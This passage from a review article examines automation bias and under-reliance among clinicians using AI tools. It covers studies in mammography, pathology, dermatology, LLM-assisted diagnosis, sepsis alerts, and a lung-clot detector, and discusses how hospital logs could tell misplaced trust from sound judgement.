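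Review time would not have revealed the missed cancers either. Readers took a median of 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more, so short reviews are normal for the cases in which omission errors occur. A screening service could check whether its readers recall fewer women with unmarked mammograms than before the AI was introduced, but a good device should also reduce these recalls, by sparing healthy women. Only later cancer diagnoses would show whether readers had missed cancers. The study itself relied on pathology results or three years of follow-up.

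In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, because even experienced radiologists may overlook a change in performance after a software update. Such tests would measure how often the AI misses cancers, and so how often omission errors are possible, but not how many of those cancers the readers also miss.

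### Right judgements given up for wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. The estimate matters because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts assessed 20 images without AI and, after a two-week break, assessed them again with estimates from a working AI model that was highly accurate on about half of them. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing.

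The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, where automation bias means that wrong advice overturned a right judgement. This rate is 38 reversals divided by all 560 estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right or the expert's initial judgement was wrong. Among right judgements that met wrong advice, the share overturned must be higher, but the paper does not report it.

In another 29 cases, the experts changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one. More than half of the 67 changes to the AI's answer were therefore for the worse, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the AI, because pathologists vary a good deal on this task. Someone who estimates 24% one week may estimate 27% two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without AI to measure this.

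A hospital's log would contain the AI's estimate and the signed estimate, so all 38 reversals would appear as agreement. To find them, the hospital would need someone to count the cells in a sample of images. Counting is accurate but too slow for routine use.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' answers before showing them the model's, so they could measure how often physicians gave up a right answer when the model was wrong. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of those (35%) the physician gave up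 the right answer.

Nearly all these losses occurred when a source seemed to support the wrong answer. Physicians who saw support in at least one source gave up 15 of 23 right answers, while those who saw none gave up 2 of 25. It is uncertain whether the apparent support caused the losses, because physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, many of these physicians were misled even though they had examined the evidence, which is what a high rate of opening sources is supposed to indicate. A log that included first answers would show 127 changes after a disagreement. Of these, 110 were corrections and 17 were mistakes, but the log could not distinguish them without an answer key.

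AI errors were much rarer in a randomised crossover trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The table compares these results with those of the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment.

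| Task | Right judgements lost to wrong advice | Share of all decisions | Share of cases where the AI was wrong and the clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cell percentages | 38 | 6.8% of 560 | Not reported |
| Dermatology questions | 17 | 2.3% of 736 | 35% of 48 |
| Skin lesions | 82 | 1.5% of 5,352 | 14% of 569 |
| Lung pathology | 12 | 0.2% of 5,264 | At least 10%, since the AI was wrong only 120 times |

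The share of all decisions depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong, a rate the experimenters often chose. The last column (100% minus correct self-reliance) is a better guide to how clinicians respond to an AI error.

### Wrong advice from language models

A randomised trial can measure the effect of wrong advice without recording clinicians' judgements before they see it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

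Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

The effect on someone who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the measured effect. The scores appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, and only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training did not fully protect physicians from the model's errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had received it.

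A hospital log would show who opened each recommendation, and a physician who never opened one can't have copied its mistake. But the log would not show which recommendations were wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested cues that might partly fill this gap. Their trial gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

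A hospital could calculate similar ratings in the background and see how often its doctors accept advice with a low rating. This would pick out cases for an expert to review, but the ratings would not replace a reference standard, because different models can make the same mistake.

### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice a faulty AI when they see how their patients fare. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

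In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Patients given the drug | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
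| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the false labels led physicians to treat the "low sensitivity" group less often than the other group. If they had treated it as often, about five more of each physician's 30 patients in that group would have recovered. In the second experiment, the physicians believed the labels and also believed that a useless drug worked.

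A physician who follows such labels sees little of the evidence against them. In the first experiment, physicians left an average of only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians had no other information about the patients, nobody told them that the classification was unproven, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is stronger for the early treatment decisions than for the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The participants were also online volunteers who said they were doctors. In a real clinic, they would have much more information.

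In this experiment, an analyst with a log of every patient's outcome could have judged the labels better than the physicians did. One physician's results are too few to be reliable, but the 105 physicians in the first experiment treated about 2,800 "high sensitivity" and 1,750 "low sensitivity" patients in total. The recovery rate would have been close to 70% in both groups, so the analyst could have seen that the labels were worthless without any expert review. A monitor that tracked only agreement would have shown that physicians followed the labels, but not that the labels were wrong. In a real hospital, the analyst would also have to allow for other differences between the groups, such as how ill the patients were.

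### Experience, confidence and time pressure

Most studies find that less experienced clinicians are more likely to follow wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment that found the largest differences, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the cases with deliberately conflicting advice, and the least experienced were the most susceptible.

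The evidence from autism diagnosis is much weaker than the percentages make it look. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees four children's records each. For two of the records, software underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Participants decided correctly in 62.5% of cases when the suggestion was right and 40% when it was wrong, but the 40% is based on only ten decisions. Fully trained clinicians got four of their six right, and trainees got none of their four right.

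Those ten decisions concerned only two children, whose records may have been harder to judge. The software wrongly suggested that one of them was not autistic. For this child, three of six participants decided correctly without the software and two of six with it. In routine care, the log would show a negative suggestion and no referral, just as it would for a child who needed none. Monitoring would not find the mistake until someone diagnosed the child with autism.

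The breast screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study missed many more cancers with AI, despite having a median of 14 years' experience. Perhaps experience helps clinicians reject a wrong suggestion more than it helps them find something the AI has left unmarked. It may also make them less willing to accept good advice. When the autism software was right, trained clinicians decided correctly in 56% of cases and trainees in 69%, although each figure is based on 16 decisions.

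The studies measured confidence at different times, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. Confidence after seeing the output may partly come from the AI. In the autism study, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right, so asking clinicians how sure they were of their final decisions would not have alerted a hospital to these errors.

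Attitudes to AI also predict reliance inconsistently. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither general attitudes nor the AI's perceived reliability predicted how often physicians gave the drug or how closely they followed the labels. But in Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists accepted more advice if they trusted the system more. One possible reason for the difference is that the dermatologists could judge the images for themselves, while Vinas and colleagues' physicians had only a label and a series of outcomes.

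Time pressure made the pathology experts rely more on the AI. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. Wrong advice overturned right judgements equally often in both conditions, in 19 of 280 estimates each. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, because the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 errors in each group and a wide spread among them, that difference could easily be due to chance.

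Earlier research on time pressure has had mixed results, and a countdown differs from a long queue of cases at the end of a shift. Hospitals could use their own logs to check whether signed estimates match the AI's more closely when the queue is long, which requires no reference standard. A closer match would suggest that staff rely on the AI more when they are busy, but it would not show whether patients are worse off.

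### From experiments to practice

A hospital should not apply an overall percentage from an experiment to its own workload. Suppose a device is wrong on 2% of 20,000 scans a year, or 400 scans, and clinicians who would have been right alone follow its wrong advice 10% to 35% of the time, roughly the range in the table above. Wrong advice would then cause at most 40 to 140 errors a year. Applying the 7% from the pathology experiment to all 20,000 scans would give 1,400 errors.

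Even the 10% to 35% may not apply in clinical practice. In the mammography study, the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, which gave attentive readers good reason to doubt it. A device that is right 98 times out of 100 gives much less reason for doubt, so clinicians may miss a larger share of its errors. But they may also take more care when a real patient could be harmed. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment with inaccurate advice, acknowledges that a web-based test poorly captures the risk of a decision and leaves out physicians' conversations with each other about patients.

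Evidence from routine care is sparse. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of heart tracings that a computer wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. A hospital can look for such commission errors by having an expert reread the tracings that the computer labelled as atrial fibrillation.

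A more recent trial in real care offers limited reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, which the paper calls compelling evidence against direct adoption. However, the comparison covered all the notes together and did not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. If a physician copied one wrong diagnosis in every fifty consultations, their notes would look much like everyone else's.

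## Under-reliance: correct advice ignored or overridden

Clinicians can also harm patients by disregarding correct AI output. Suppose a sepsis system correctly warns about four patients on the same night. Dr F never opens the warning. Dr G closes it a second after opening it. Dr H reads it, checks the patient's blood results and decides that recent surgery explains the fever. Dr I agrees with the warning but orders antibiotics six hours later, when the patient is already in shock. If the hospital counts every warning without antibiotics within three hours as an override, it will record four overrides, even though the doctors did four different things.

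### Four ways of not using good advice

| Behaviour | Trace in the log | Innocent explanation for the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Never opening the output | The output was available, but no opening event precedes the decision | A colleague had read the output and passed it on |
| Opening and dismissing it | The output closes within a second or two, with no evidence viewed and no order changed | The clinician had already dealt with the same warning |
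| Considering and rejecting it | The clinician opens results or images, perhaps enters a reason, then decides against the output | The advice was wrong for this patient |
| Accepting it too late | The final decision matches the output, but comes after it could have helped | The clinician acted in time and wrote it up later |

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has records of several of these behaviours. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. They use AI Consult, a language model tool that comments on their notes during the visit. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024. Clinicians used the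 tool in 21.7% of these visits, and use rose from 4% to 47% over the period.

The clinicians told interviewers that they might skip the tool when a case looked familiar. That is sensible if they recognise familiar cases correctly, but the logs can't show whether they did, because the model produced no advice to compare with their decisions unless someone pressed the button. Obong’o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians may underuse any tool that gives advice only on request.

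Clinicians who opened the advice often made no changes either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used this first version. The advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of the visits, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Much of this inaction was probably not under-reliance, because the reviewers had no safety concern about 63% of the original notes. Although clinicians often left their notes unchanged, they adopted, at least in part, 67 of the 115 suggestions that the reviewers considered harmful.

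Late warnings became a problem when Penda redesigned the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first considered running the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda decided instead to run the model whenever the clinician finished a section of the notes, but some clinicians still wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Such a case would look like a rejected warning in the log unless an analyst compared the time of the warning with the time the pharmacy dispensed the drug.

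### How radiologists weighed AI predictions

Rejecting advice after considering it is the hardest of the four behaviours to assess, because the right decision depends on how much weight the advice deserved. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight radiologists gave to AI advice. In the August 2026 version, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

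The researchers used three designs. In the first, no radiologist saw the same patient twice. In the second, radiologists assessed each patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, they assessed each patient first without AI and then with it. The last two designs therefore provide each radiologist's assessments of the same X-ray with and without the AI. The reference standard was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

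The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas having the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did not ignore the AI, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% when they saw its predictions. Most of this change would not show up in a hospital's record of final reports. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was uncertain.

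To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs. It uses the odds that a finding is present and the AI's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given AI output is among patients with the finding than among those without it:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who combined the information perfectly would give the AI and their own judgement a weight of 1 each (*b* = *d* = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own judgement.

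Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20% (odds of 0.25). The AI gives an output that is six times as common in patients with the finding, based on information the radiologist did not have. The odds should rise to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. If the radiologist gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own judgement full weight, the odds rise only to 0.25 × 6^0.26, which is about 0.4, or 28%. A radiologist who recommends follow-up above 50% will therefore not recommend it. The log will show the output as rejected, although it raised the radiologist's estimate.

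The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability of disease at 60%, which is odds of 1.5. The AI then gives a middling score. Among patients in general, that score is three times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, because most healthy people score close to zero. But among patients whose X-ray shows such a shadow, the score is only half as common in those with the disease as in those without it, because the AI usually gives real disease a higher score. The score should therefore lower the radiologist's odds to 0.75, a probability of 43%. If the radiologist treats it as independent evidence, the odds instead triple to 4.5, a probability of 82%.

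In this second example, giving the AI too little weight reduces the error. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist ends at 67% rather than 82%. Encouraging the radiologist to trust the AI more would make the answer more accurate in the first example but less accurate in the second. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these errors, leaving a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone is usually better than combining them.

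A low opinion of the AI probably doesn't explain the low weight. The radiologists had received information about the AI's accuracy and seen its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% of those who answered the final survey thought it inaccurate. Results varied between radiologists, and 48% of them did better on average when they had the AI. The experiment covered two broad categories of finding and an academic algorithm from 2019, so the exact weights may not apply to other devices. A hospital could not estimate the weights its own radiologists give to AI advice from ordinary logs, because these don't contain the radiologists' first judgements or their probabilities.

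### Why false alarms reduce the response to true ones

The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system built into Epic's health records, is a well-known example of a poor alert. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent evaluation some years ago found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, which means staff have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. After repeated false alarms, they expect the next alert to be false too, and a true alert looks the same on the screen. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

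That figure could reflect good or bad judgement. Of 100 alerts, 12 would be true. If staff acknowledged 13 at random, they would probably respond to only one or two of the true alerts. If they could recognise the patients who were really ill, their 13 might include all 12. The two published percentages may also come from different hospitals, and acknowledging an alert does not necessarily mean treating the patient.

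Whether overriding an alert is a mistake also depends on the action it recommends. A two-minute check is probably worth making for a 12% chance of sepsis, so ignoring an alert that recommends one would be a mistake even though most alerts are false. If the alert recommends immediate antibiotics, following it every time would mean treating 88 patients without sepsis for every 12 with it. Overriding most of those alerts after a quick look at the patient would be good practice.

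Clinicians may also ignore a correct AI alert because they receive so many other alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.7 million interruptive alerts in Mayo Clinic's hospital system in the first half of 2023. In *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, a review of interviews and similar studies, one general practitioner describes so many prompts on the screen that "you don't see everything". Doctors who ignore a new, accurate sepsis alert in these conditions may have formed no opinion of it. An analyst should therefore count all the alerts each clinician received that day, including those from other systems.

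### Finding the faulty alerts

The Mayo figures are from 2023 and concern ordinary reminders, not AI alerts, but the method would work for both. Of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians took no action on these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Al Wahsh and colleagues showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff and asked why people overrode them.

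In several cases the alert was at fault. One was meant to make nurses arrange an assessment for patients with suicidal thoughts, but an old diagnosis in the patient's record, such as depression, could trigger it whatever the reason for admission. Nurses took no action on 98% of these alerts. Another prompted doctors to verify a patient's medicine list. The list did need checking, but the alert reached the wrong person at the wrong time because it appeared when doctors opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Doctors took no action on 99% of these alerts.

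Overrides of a third alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. At about that time, the hospital system had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, which changed the precautions staff were supposed to take. Someone looking only at the override rate might have concluded that nurses had become careless or stopped trusting the alert.

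The reasons clinicians enter when they override an alert can help show whether they rejected its advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared (60%). In 650 of those overrides (88%), they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient", which postponed a decision rather than rejecting the advice. A hospital could check later entries to see whether the doctor repeated the measurement.

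Doctors also wrote 98 comments. In some they disagreed with the recommendation, and in others they left the decision to another physician or said that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. If several comments mention intolerance, a simple fix would be to make the alert check for known intolerances before it appears. Reading thousands of comments takes time, and *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) describes using a language model to summarise them.

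However, comments are a poor basis for estimating how many overrides were justified. In a study of two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), clinicians gave no reason for 38% of overrides. For another 43%, they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't say why they overrode the alert. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters such as "CCCC". Alert fatigue probably also makes clinicians less willing to explain their overrides.

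Experts can instead review individual cases, as researchers have long had them do for medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews those studies. The same approach can show how clinicians respond to correct warnings from AI.

### Correct warnings in real care

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Patients whose clinicians acted on an alert within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than patients whose alerts went unaddressed. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classes the study as a prospective cohort, so clinicians were not randomly assigned to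 respond quickly or slowly. Clinicians on a well-staffed ward may both answer alerts sooner and give better care in other ways, so the difference does not show how many deaths slow responses caused.

Some systems warn clinicians only after they have made a decision. In German breast screening, a "safety net" alert appears when a radiologist has judged a mammogram normal but the AI has classified it as highly suspicious. Because the radiologist decides before seeing the alert, the system can record that first judgement with no extra work from the radiologist, and an analyst can see whether it changed after the alert.

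Penda's second version of AI Consult, introduced in January 2025, also responds to what the clinician has written. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She says she would have missed it on any other day. A log could contain the warning and the referral, but what she would have done without the tool can be learned only from her own account.

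Penda monitored clinicians' responses using the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last verdict on any part of the notes was red. If the clinician fixes the problem, the model runs again and will probably return yellow or green. Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons for a high rate, which cannot be distinguished from the rate alone: clinicians did not see the warnings, did not read them, or read them and chose not to act.

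Penda gave the tool to only half of its clinicians. For the others, the model ran in the background and stored its warnings without showing them. At first, the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the warnings had made almost no difference. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the others. The hidden warnings let Penda rule out an easier mix of patients as the cause of the fall.

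Clinicians could lower their rate by writing notes that met the model's criteria without treating patients any better. But at least some of the improvement appears to have been real. Independent physicians in the study, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that saw the warnings.

A visit left in red did not always contain a mistake, as the physicians' ratings show.

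| Part of the visit | Error rate when left in red | Error rate when left in green |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 68% | 34% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 21% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 31% |

A final red verdict on treatment was a sign of trouble, but a red verdict on tests was no more informative than a green one, although this estimate is imprecise. Penda would therefore have had good reason to ask why clinicians ignored warnings about treatment, and much less reason to worry about those on tests.

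The most direct evidence on whether clinicians were right to ignore the tool comes from a later randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues). Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from 2025 and judged both the advice and whether the clinician's response was justified. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases.

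| Clinician's response | Cases | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

According to the experts, clinicians were wrong in 214 of the 232 cases in which they disregarded the advice, which is strong evidence of under-reliance in real care. The table also shows that clinicians overrode 23% of the alerts if partial adherence counts as acceptance, but 80% if it counts as rejection. More than two-thirds of the responses that the experts considered unjustified were cases of partial adherence.

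The experts may have judged some clinicians too harshly, since the notes may not record a patient's refusal or a drug shortage. Some red alerts flagged missing information, such as unrecorded vital signs, and leaving these unresolved does not necessarily harm anyone. Among the trial's 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, so it does not show how much benefit patients missed when clinicians disregarded good advice.

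### Mistrust of a good device or rejection of a bad one

A high override rate can be the correct response to a device whose alerts are mostly false, as the earlier example of two stroke hospitals showed. To find out whether the overrides are correct, a hospital has to check a sample of alerts against a reference standard.

The sample of alerts should include those that clinicians accepted as well as those they overrode, so that the hospital can compare responses to true and false alerts. If clinicians override 90% of false alerts and 20% of true ones, they are judging individual cases fairly well. If they override 80% of both, they are not distinguishing true alerts from false ones. They may be dismissing alerts unread, or the alert and the patient's record may contain too little information for anyone to tell which alerts are true.

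A device update provides another way to test for mistrust. If the update raises the share of correct alerts from 12% to 70% and clinicians still override most alerts six months later, they may be judging the new version by the old one's record. Their low opinion of the device was reasonable before the update but would now be mistrust. They might also not know about the update, in which case the hospital could show them recent results.

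The hospital can establish mistrust only if it also asks clinicians what they believe. A nurse who thinks that 10% of alerts are right does not mistrust a system whose alerts are right 12% of the time, even if she ignores one that turns out to be right. The same belief would be mistrust if the alerts were right 70% of the time, however she responded to them.

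## Telling misplaced trust from sound judgement in routine care

The lung-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues provides one of the most detailed records of clinicians using an AI device in daily work. It covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot blocking an artery in the lungs), which 389 radiologists signed between May 2012 and August 2024 at eight sites of a large US academic health system. The sites introduced the device between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious region. After the first year, radiologists rejected far fewer of its flags. This may be because they learned that the flags were good or because they stopped checking them.

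### How often the radiologists agreed with the device

The AI output exists for only 53,880 of the scans, which 169 radiologists read.

| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| **Device flagged a clot** | 8.9% of scans | 1.7% |
| **Device raised no flag** | 1.6% | 87.8% |

On average, a radiologist agreed with 84% of flags and 97% of negative outputs. These averages give a radiologist who read seven scans the same weight as one who read a thousand. Counting every scan equally gives 83.7% and 98.2%, respectively.

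Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the device's negative outputs more readily than its flags. But the gap may have little to do with trust, because it is easy to agree about negatives when nine scans in ten show no clot. Reversing the comparison produces the same gap. The device had flagged 85% of the scans that radiologists called positive and left unflagged 98% of those they called negative, although it had no access to their reports.

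In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of flags. By year two the rate had dropped to 12% or 13% (the paper gives both figures), then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they disagreed with 2% to 3% of negative outputs.

The radiologists also differed widely. At the 95th percentile, the rejection rate was around 65% at first, 30% by year two and about 50% by year five. The median rate fell from about 20% to zero. Some of this spread is probably chance. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read 300 between them, which would have included only about 32 flags, and someone who sees two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. The 42 busiest radiologists saw about 100 flags each, enough to distinguish a reader who rejects 5% from one who rejects 30%. A hospital should compare individuals only at volumes like these.

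Women accepted 88.4% of flags and men 82.0%. Women also overrode more of the negative outputs (4.0% against 2.2%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. If both differences are real, women may have had a lower threshold for reporting a clot, whatever the device showed.

### Hovering over the alert

The vendor's log also recorded whether the radiologist rested the pointer on the alert before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues calculated the share of flags that each of 153 radiologists hovered over, then divided the radiologists into four groups.

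| Group | Average share of flags hovered over | Agreement with flags |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8.3% | 80.9% |
| Second | 17.8% | 87.7% |
| Third | 26.3% | 90.9% |
| Highest | 44.5% | 80.8% |

Agreement was highest at moderate engagement and about 81% at both the lowest and highest levels. The paper suggests that the least engaged group bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the most engaged group examined the evidence and found reasons to reject some flags. If so, two departments with the same rejection rate could have opposite problems, or only one of them could have a problem.

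This explanation is plausible but untested. The differences between the groups are only moderately strong evidence of a real pattern (p = 0.029). The comparison is also between radiologists, so it does not show whether a radiologist was more likely to reject the flags they hovered over, or whose rejections were right. A radiologist who checks flags carefully should reject mostly false ones, whereas one who bypasses the alerts will also reject true flags whenever their own reading misses the clot. An expert review of rejected flags from both groups could test this.

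### What repeat scans show

Later scans are one possible way to check whether the radiologist or the device was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI output, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. According to the abstract, when the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the device had not flagged, 54% of repeat scans had neither a clot diagnosis nor a flag.

That percentage is based on very few patients. The published percentages and test statistics correspond to 48 patients with a clot that only the radiologist reported and 26 with a flag that the radiologist rejected.

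| First scan | Patients with a repeat scan | Both found a clot on the repeat | Both found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist reported a clot | 48 | 7 | 26 |
| Only the device flagged a clot | 26 | 8 | 17 |

In another 15 of the 48, the radiologist again reported a clot that the device did not flag.

A clot may have been present at the first scan even if the second shows none, because patients diagnosed with a clot usually receive treatment for it. Even when the radiologist and the device both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again on only 36% of repeat scans. The eight patients with rejected flags and later clots may have had a clot at the first scan or developed one afterwards. Patients who return within a month are also unusual, since most have new symptoms or an uncertain first result. The repeat scans therefore can't show what share of the roughly 940 rejected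 flags were correct.

### When the report serves as the answer

Most hospitals have no independent confirmation of the diagnosis for most scans. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) used radiologists' reports instead to assess a commercial clot detector on 30,678 scans at Emory University's 17 facilities, and calculated a positive predictive value of 92.3%. However, the radiologists had seen the detector's output before writing their reports, so the figure is the share of flags that they accepted and can't be used to detect over-reliance.

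The figure also leaves out 9,812 of the original 40,490 scans, because their reports were inconclusive about a clot or described the images as inadequate. These exclusions make sense when testing a device, but a study of reliance has to include the doubtful scans, where advice is most likely to sway a radiologist.

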